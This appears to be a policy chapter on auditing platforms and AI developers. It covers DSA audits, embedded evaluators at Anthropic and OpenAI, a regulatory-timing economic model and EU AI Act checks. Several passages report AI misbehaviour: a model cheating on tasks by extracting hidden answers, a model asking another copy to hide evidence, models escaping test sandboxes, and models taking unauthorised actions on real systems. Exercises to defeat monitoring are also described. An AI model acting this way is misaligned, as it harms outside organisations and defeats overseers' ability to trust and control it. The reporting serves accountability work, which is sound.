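X argued that its positive audit counted in its favour. The European Commission replied that audits inform its supervision, but it doesn't have to accept their conclusions at face value. This limits the damage a lenient audit can do, because a platform can't use one as a defence. But an audit is of little use to a regulator if the regulator has to repeat the auditor's work.

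X agreed in 2026 to improve the repository and researchers' access to data. An outside firm will check the changes, and X must fully implement any recommendations the firm makes (Eunews, 2026). Auditors have no such power in the ordinary yearly audit. A legal challenge to the December decision is also before the EU courts. It disputes, among other things, whether the Commission may treat Elon Musk and several X companies as a single economic entity (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

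Scott (2026) reports in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that fines under the Digital Services Act totalled €870 million by 9 December 2026, and that AliExpress and Temu owed 86% of this. Neither case is a good test of auditors' judgement, because AliExpress's first auditor had given no opinion on the company's handling of systemic risk and Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025.

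### Who pays, who sets the benchmarks, and who stays silent

Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. While the law was still a draft, the Counter Extremism Project (2021) warned that an auditor might give a good result to protect its consulting work for the same client. The final law includes some safeguards. FTI, which audited X, declared that nobody on its team had worked on any X matter in the 12 months before the audit or would provide such services in the 12 months after it, and that its fee did not depend on the result. These safeguards reduce the conflict of interest, but a platform that dislikes its auditor can still hire another.

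X's change of auditor looks suspicious, though it does not prove a motive. Only X and AliExpress had switched auditors among the 19 platforms with two rounds of audits by the end of 2025. Albert points out that other EU rules require companies to rotate their auditors. But X had good reason to expect BDO to be less critical, because BDO belonged to an industry group that advised auditors to withhold opinions on matters under investigation.

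The group reasons that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. BDO likewise said it did not know what criteria the Commission was applying. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The official reason is more persuasive for broad questions, such as whether X had done enough to protect elections, than for narrow ones, such as whether an API works, which an auditor can test without the Commission's files. FTI's audit also shows that auditors can give opinions during an investigation, even if some turn out to be wrong.

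Another criticism is that platforms help set the standard by which auditors judge them. BDO listed "developing benchmarks" among X's responsibilities, and acknowledged that different acceptable benchmarks could produce materially different results. CCIA Europe (2023), a technology trade association, had asked for flexible audit rules that relied on existing practice. The European Commission wanted rigorous procedures from the start but also left room for good practice to develop. Leaving that room was sensible for a first audit, when nobody had done one before, but it becomes harder to justify each year that auditors and platforms go without a shared standard.

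In July 2025 the Commission published more specific guidelines on protecting minors. Scott and Jahangir found that most platforms compared their own practices with these guidelines in their 2026 reports. Pornhub still refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. FTI, the firm that X had replaced, audited Pornhub. It rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

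Platforms had not published all of their 2026 reports by 1 December. On 4 December the Commission opened a six-week consultation on how well the law is working, as part of a review due by November 2027. The Commission has not yet ruled on whether auditors may withhold opinions while it investigates.

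## Outside assessors inside AI companies: access from development to incident review

An audit under the Digital Services Act covers the past year of use, while the companies that build the most advanced AI models have usually invited outside evaluators shortly before a release. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4, and lets them apply their own methods. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company. These assessors count as contracted auditors even when they take no money.

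### Testing a nearly finished model

The non-profit METR has tested both companies' models since 2023, and its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 illustrates the usual arrangement. METR received both the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, along with the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers (METR, 2026). OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about its safety claims. METR did not state how long it had for testing. It complained of having little time to test two earlier OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

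METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted cheating, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
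|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

A task of 11,400 hours would take one person more than five years of full-time work. METR regarded none of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That is reasonable for a model close to the trend, but the argument from the trend would fail for a model that has jumped well ahead of it, which is the kind an evaluator most needs to catch.

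METR focused on what the model could do. For evidence of how it tended to behave, METR relied partly on incidents that OpenAI reported from internal use, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed these incidents, because the company would then probably notice worse ones. By the same reasoning, METR might worry more about a later model that appeared to misbehave less, since it could have either improved or learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that traditional testing before release can't determine which.

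OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's text. METR changed none of its conclusions after their review, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### Why release is a poor boundary

Companies often use new models internally long before releasing them. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, describes how a model might start running inside the company without permission during this period, or tamper with the model that will replace it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning, which an evaluator who has only the finished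 model cannot check. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examined how well four models could tell tests from real use.

An AI model can harm people outside the company while it is still being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The incident ended with an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo argues that a check of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. If deployment begins when a system's outputs affect real people, OpenAI had already deployed these models during testing.

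Assessors can instead schedule audits by date. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to the most capable models they were using internally at the time. This kind of assessment can cover a model that a company never intends to release. But the companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw, and any of them could have introduced a stronger model the day after the assessment closed.

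Evaluators can also test a company's safeguards. In March 2026 METR published the results of a staff member's three-week attempt to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which testers could not have found with access only to a finished model.

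### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving such access to METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it wants outsiders to examine the material and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and work in Anthropic's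 offices.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms in more detail. The METR team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

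OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, each with a narrower task. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

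The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, because Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve the models, whereas an audit should let somebody hold the company to account.

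| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert oversight | OpenAI's tests of how its models behave |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
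| Further limits on publication | No veto by the company | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The last and most serious limit on Transluce is that the public will learn nothing from this pilot about OpenAI's internal use of models, which is among the main reasons for placing assessors inside a company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body that oversees the company will see them. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

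Apollo's rule about staff has a better justification, since an employee may be mistaken. But it also lets OpenAI withhold information that only its employees know. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work, including by reporting that OpenAI declined to confirm a finding. OpenAI would therefore have something to lose by refusing.

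OpenAI may also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published in September included time to fix findings before they are published. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit. It is harder to defend for a finding that the company broke its own rules, because keeping that secret protects nobody outside the company.

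Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages can include issues that formal records omit. In April 2025, OpenAI staff discussed the GPT-4o update's flattery on Slack, but the formal review recorded no explicit warning about it. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

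OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its own part doesn't, and describes its access as not comparable to an employee's.

### Conclusions without the evidence

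METR began working inside Anthropic before the October announcement. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

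METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate came mainly from a combined benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but this is much less certain than the acceleration itself.

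METR published the assessment a week after finishing it, but readers can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a far broader right than the one it announced in October, probably because an earlier agreement still applied.

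METR responded with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgement about the evidence it could not discuss. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this test. The narrower categories should help next time, though much of what interests a competitor might still count as a detail of model architecture.

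### An audit after four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. An outside partner had built the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case and corrected the company's first explanation. (Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.)

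The incidents were hard to find because they were rare. The first three consisted of six test runs, which Anthropic found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. A random sample of 5,000 would have had about a one in five chance of including any of the six. The scan missed some transcripts, including the fourth incident, and staff noticed the gap only while assembling records for METR's outside investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

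In July Anthropic had treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation. To test this explanation, its staff restarted the models from points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, behaved much the same when the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when those signs were unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed this. It went ahead much less often when the staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

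Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults: the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they recklessly pursued their assigned task. The company found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond that task. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Auditors should be careful about drawing the same inference from a chain of thought, since pre-release evaluations rely on the same material.

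Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. None had given a model a task with no permitted solution together with mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real. When Anthropic built such a test afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

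All four incidents happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release. One involved a research model that Anthropic used only internally, and another involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. An audit of released models would not have covered either of these models.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic now sets requirements for partners that want to test unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

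The September assessment was Anthropic's account of its own models. METR has since agreed to investigate independently, at first for eight weeks. It has access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information, so it can check which transcripts Anthropic left out and how the company interpreted the rest.

### Whose expectations the assessors test

Assessors have mostly compared these companies with standards that the companies wrote. For example, Anthropic set an early warning threshold for models that could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. But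 a company that decides for itself whether its models have crossed a threshold has a reason to wait for clearer evidence.

An outside review can also make a company improve its argument. METR (2026) found in May that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires leading developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's framework under this law, and also covers its duties under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Because the authorities can hold the company to its framework, an assessor who finds that the company has not followed it may have found a breach of the law. This makes the assessor's work more important, but it also gives the company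 another reason to control what the assessor publishes.

In autumn 2026 companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge rather than a statute, in which they promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November pilots as a way of honouring the accord. That promise doesn't settle how much evaluators may see, so Transluce's six weeks and METR's much deeper access at Anthropic can both count as keeping it.

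Congress has not made any of this compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the AI policy outlet Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That rule alone would not cover the company's internal use of the model before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

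### Independence, and whether staff will talk

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects Anthropic's comparison, arguing that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

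METR's record counts in its favour. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR has other funding, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic's risk reports. However, it agreed in November that the risk was low, so the disagreement did not threaten Anthropic's use of a valuable model. A finding that Anthropic should stop using one would be a much harder test for both organisations.

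Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. These criteria may become harder to apply as the work grows. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That could greatly increase the number of qualified assessors, but Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

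An assessor inside a company also needs employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

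The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI is entitled to protect confidential information, and an employee can share too much with an assessor even for a good reason. But the three researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, and the messages could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who notices a problem may now hesitate to mention it to an assessor. The lists of approved staff in the November pilots could reassure some employees that they are allowed to talk, but they also make it easy for OpenAI to identify who talked to an assessor.

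## A formal model of when to set rules and when to check them

A rule can govern one stage of a system's life while an auditor checks compliance at another. For example, a regulator might forbid lenders from training a model on applicants' race, but inspect a lender's training data only after its model has refused an unusual number of Black applicants. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) call the stage a rule governs its "rule timing" and the stage when someone checks compliance its "scrutiny timing". They classify regulations by these two choices and compare some of them in a simple economic model.

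*In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, a 2015 law review article, explains that the timing of regulation would not matter in a world of perfect information, fully rational people, and complete markets for credit or insurance. Gillis and colleagues also assume that people are rational, but they do not assume perfect information, because a firm has to choose its algorithm before it knows the conditions in which it will be used. They also limit how severely the regulator can punish the firm.

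### Six possible combinations

The framework divides a system's life into the time before training, the time between training and deployment, and the time after deployment. Gillis and colleagues call these *ex ante*, *ex interim* and *ex post*. (Birhane and colleagues use *ex ante* more broadly, for everything before deployment.)

| What the rule governs | Check before training | Check before deployment | Check after deployment |
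|---|---|---|---|
| Choices before training, such as which inputs to use | A licensing body confirms that the firm will not use a forbidden input | An assessor confirms this before the firm may deploy the model | An investigator looks for the forbidden input after the model has done harm |
| The trained model | Impossible | The firm documents and reports how the model weighs its inputs | An investigator asks whether faulty training caused a gap between groups |
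| Outcomes in use | Impossible | Impossible | An analyst measures the model's real effect on different groups |

Three combinations are impossible because an auditor can't check something that doesn't exist yet. Before training there is no model to inspect, and before deployment there are no real outcomes. An auditor can predict outcomes by testing the model, but this checks the model, not the outcomes themselves.

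In any of the six combinations, the rule may be a mandate, which requires particular conduct, or an evaluation obligation, which requires a process such as identifying risks. Gillis and colleagues cite examples of both from the EU's AI Act, which requires representative training data (a mandate) and a risk management system (an evaluation obligation).

### How the model works

The model is a game between a firm and a regulator:

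1. Before training, the regulator may limit the firm to a set of permitted decision rules, F₀.
2. The firm sees its training data, τ, and chooses a decision rule, f, which turns information about a person into a decision.
3. Before deployment, the regulator may check whether f belongs to another permitted set, F̂τ, which can depend on the training data.
4. The firm deploys f and meets the real conditions, θ. It earns a profit, Πθ(f), and the regulator receives a utility, Uθ(f), which measures how well the result serves aims such as fairness or financial stability.
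5. The regulator may check whether the measured outcomes, gθ(f), fall within an acceptable range, Gθ, and punish the firm if they don't.

Without regulation, the firm chooses the f that maximises E[Πθ(f) | τ], its expected profit given the training data. The regulator would prefer the f that maximises E[Uθ(f) | τ]. Regulation can help when the two choices differ.

### A lender with three options

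Gillis and colleagues illustrate the model with a lender that can choose among three rules. The risky rule gives credit to many people, the conservative rule gives it only to very safe borrowers, and the imprecise rule adds pointless errors. The results depend on whether the economy turns out to be stable or unstable.

| Decision rule | Lender's profit, stable / unstable | Regulator's utility, stable / unstable | Visible outcome, stable / unstable |
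|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 / 2 | 5 / −1 | Great / bad |
| Conservative | 4 / 1 | 2 / 2 | Good / good |
| Imprecise | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Bad / bad |

The training data are encouraging three-quarters of the time, and when they are, the economy has a two-thirds chance of being stable. When the data are discouraging, the economy is certain to be unstable.

After encouraging data, the lender and the regulator both prefer the risky rule, which gives the regulator an expected utility of 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × (−1) = 3, compared with 2 for the conservative rule. After discouraging data, the regulator prefers the conservative rule, but the lender still prefers the risky one because it would earn 2 from it and only 1 from the conservative rule.

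The next table compares five ways to regulate the lender. Inspecting the trained rule costs the regulator c, and the other checks are free. (One line in the chapter gives the inspection cost as zero, which must be a slip, since the results depend on c.)

| Regulation | Rule the lender chooses | Regulator's expected utility | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always risky | 2 | 4 |
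| Ban the risky rule before training | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Punish every bad outcome severely | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspect the trained rule before deployment | Risky after encouraging data, conservative after discouraging data | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Inspect the lender's choice only if the risky rule meets an unstable economy | Risky after encouraging data, conservative after discouraging data | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

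The ban fails because it applies regardless of the training data. The severe penalty also fails, because it replaces the lender's profit with −6 whenever the outcome is bad, even if the lender was just unlucky. Even after encouraging data, the risky rule would earn only 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × (−6) = 2 on average, while the conservative rule would earn 3. The lender therefore chooses the conservative rule, and creditworthy people go without loans.

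Inspection before deployment avoids both problems. The regulator can allow the risky rule when the data support it and forbid it when they don't. This beats the first three options as long as c is below 0.75.

### When checking the trained model is worth it

If inspection were free and the regulator fully understood the algorithm, checking the trained rule would never be worse than banning certain rules before training, because the regulator could apply the same ban later. It could even reject every rule except the one it likes best, effectively choosing the algorithm itself. Gillis and colleagues think that being able to check a trained rule before it is used is a distinctive advantage of regulating algorithms, because it is usually impossible to write down in full how a human official decides and test that in advance.

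However, the lending example makes outcome penalties look worse than they need to be. If a bad outcome reduced the lender's profit to 0 instead of −6, the lender would choose the risky rule after encouraging data and the conservative one after discouraging data. The regulator would get 2.75 and pay nothing for inspections. Any penalty that left the lender with a profit between −3 and 1 would have the same effect. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that the lighter penalty works here, but say it could fail if discouraging data left some chance of a stable economy.

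If that chance were 40%, the regulator would still prefer the conservative rule, by 2 to 1.4. But if the penalty could reduce the lender's profit no lower than zero, the lender would choose the risky rule, expecting 2.4 from it and 2.2 from the conservative one. A penalty that left the lender with −1 would make it choose the conservative rule, provided that it could pay. The reply is therefore strongest for firms that can't pay for the damage they do, and for regulators that can't work out the right penalty.

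Even a well-chosen outcome penalty is unfair to unlucky firms. With the lighter penalty in the original example, the lender always does what the regulator wants but still loses its profit a quarter of the time. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (*Unpacking the Black Box*, 2021) add that a regulator who looks only at outcomes has trouble telling bad choices from bad circumstances when outcomes are uncertain and firms dislike risk.

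Checking the trained model is also less useful when inspections cost too much or when the training data closely resemble the cases the system will meet. If the lender could always tell the coming state of the economy from the data, the risky rule could produce a bad outcome only when the lender had ignored a clear warning. The penalty of −6 would then deter bad choices without punishing the lender for bad luck.

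A simple ban may be best when the regulator has much more to lose than the firm. If the risky rule gave the regulator −5 in an unstable economy instead of −1, the regulator's expected utility from that rule after encouraging data would be 1.67, below the conservative rule's 2. The regulator would never want the risky rule and could ban it without inspecting anything. Gillis and colleagues also accept that privacy can justify restricting inputs, whatever the effect on decisions. But permitted inputs can act as proxies for forbidden ones.

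### A bad outcome as the trigger for an inspection

The regulator can judge the lender's actual choice most cheaply by waiting for a bad outcome and then inspecting how the lender chose its rule. If the lender behaves as the regulator wants, the risky rule coincides with an unstable economy a quarter of the time (3/4 × 1/3), so the expected cost of inspections is c/4. A lender that had encouraging data keeps its profit. A lender that ignored discouraging data gets −6, instead of the 1 it would have earned from the conservative rule. The penalty can be severe because it does not fall on lenders that were merely unlucky.

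American discrimination law works similarly, because a gap between groups prompts a court to examine the employer's business justification for its software. Gillis and colleagues also cite the Community Reinvestment Act, under which a bank that lends too little in the poorer areas it serves can face scrutiny of its lending policies.

An outcome can trigger an inspection only if somebody can see it. In the lending example, the conservative rule always produces a good visible outcome, even in a stable economy when many of the people it refuses would have repaid, so a lender that is too cautious would never be inspected. This is the problem of selective outcomes again. A regulator that uses defaults as its trigger will mostly catch reckless lenders.

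The threat must also be credible. In the model, it always deters the lender from using the risky rule, so inspections never find a violation. A regulator with little money would be tempted to skip them, and a lender that expected this would go back to the risky rule. Gillis and colleagues assume that the regulator commits to its policy in advance and leave weaker commitment for later work.

Finally, the threat may deter a firm from taking a known risk, but it can't undo harm from an honest mistake. The investigator also needs the data and the version of the model that the firm had when it made its choice. Only a few years later, Amsterdam could not recreate the split between its training and test cases.

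### Testing the assumptions

In the model, both the firm and the regulator know how likely each economic state is after each kind of training data, but real regulators often know less than the firms they oversee. If the regulator in the example wrongly believed that a stable economy was less than 50% likely after encouraging data, it would always forbid the risky rule. Its actual expected utility would be 2 − c, worse than with no regulation. The firm and the regulator could also share a mistaken belief if both relied on unrepresentative data.

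Gillis and colleagues don't explain how a regulator learns about a new market, but they consider a regulator that can't fully understand the algorithm. It may have to rely on a simple description, such as which inputs matter most, and that description has to capture what the regulator and the firm disagree about. In the example, a summary that picked out only the risky rule would be enough, while one that separated the imprecise rule from the other two would be useless because nobody wants the imprecise rule. The regulator could also stress-test the model by running it on chosen cases, including conditions the developers did not know about during training.

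The model also takes the firm's training data as given, although a firm can choose what to collect. If investigators judge a firm only by the information it had, the firm may prefer not to collect any. Without data, the lender would expect the stable and unstable states to be equally likely, and the risky rule would earn it 4. The regulator would expect a utility of 2 from either the risky or the conservative rule, so it would have no reason to object. A lender that collected data and obeyed the regulator would earn only 3.75. Gillis and colleagues recognise that firms and regulators may disagree about investing in good data. A separate rule requiring adequate data would reduce the problem.

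The model also simplifies by drawing a clear line between development and use. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that iterative testing and small internal trials blur this line, as Smart Check's pilot did. Regulators who want to check a system before it affects anyone have to do so before its pilot.

The firm in the model also trains and deploys its system only once, whereas many firms update theirs repeatedly. Gillis and colleagues suggest a regulator could examine the whole procedure that turns training data into a decision rule. This might suit systems that keep learning, though some training steps are manual and hard to record. Gillis and colleagues do not consider how often to repeat an audit.

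Their regulator also cannot withdraw a harmful system after deployment and can only punish the firm. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a regulator that can undo an activity at a cost and learns more about the harm only after the activity begins. They work out when the regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. Some systems are much harder to reverse than others. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, but a hospital that has reorganised its wards around an algorithm would need much longer.

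### The EU AI Act before and after sale

The AI Act combines several kinds of rule and check. Gillis and colleagues take many of their examples from it, but they once cite Article 79 for monitoring after sale, which Article 72 covers. Their chapter also predates *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and postponed its main duties for high-risk systems.

| Duty | What it governs | When somebody checks | Who checks |
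|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Data, documentation, design and the finished system | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Whether the system still meets the requirements | Throughout its use | The provider |
| Evaluation of a risky system (Article 79) | All the Act's requirements | When an authority has sufficient reason to see a risk | A national authority |

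According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers themselves assess most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. (The Commission's online text does not yet include the 2026 amendments.) Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes what a provider has to check, including its quality management and technical documentation. The assessment happens at the stage Gillis and colleagues favour, but the provider does it instead of a regulator. It counts as an audit only if the assessors did not build the system.

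The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Their providers can choose self-assessment only if they fully apply official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise an outside organisation, called a notified body, must examine the quality management system and the documentation. The notified body then keeps supervising the quality system, as the European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out.

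The European standards bodies missed deadlines for those standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By October 2026, they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. Until more appear, providers have to work out for themselves what many of the requirements mean in practice.

After selling a high-risk system, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 72* says this is to evaluate whether the system continues to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. In Gillis and colleagues' terms, this is mostly a later check on rules about the model, and does not itself set a limit on harmful outcomes. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan.

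Article 79 comes closest to inspection triggered by a bad outcome. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must check the system against all the Act's requirements. If the system fails the check, the European Commission's *Article 79* requires the authority to order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. This is more flexible than the model, because the authority can act on a risk before harm occurs and can remove the system as well as punish the firm.

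The authority can also look back at the provider's earlier choices. Article 74 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires providers of high-risk systems to give authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, where this is relevant and necessary. Access to source code requires a reasoned request and is subject to further conditions. The 2026 amendments allow the EU's AI Office to enter business premises, question staff and appoint independent auditors when it supervises a system directly. The Office can also order a company to keep data and documents that the Office needs, which helps prevent evidence from disappearing before an inspection.

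### Checks that apply before the rules do

The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, including its articles on monitoring and supervision, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But the classification of systems as high-risk, and the requirements for them, apply only from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Until those dates, the duties to assess and monitor high-risk systems have little practical effect, because providers have no high-risk requirements to assess them against. Authorities can already use Article 79 to enforce the parts of the Act that do apply, such as its bans.

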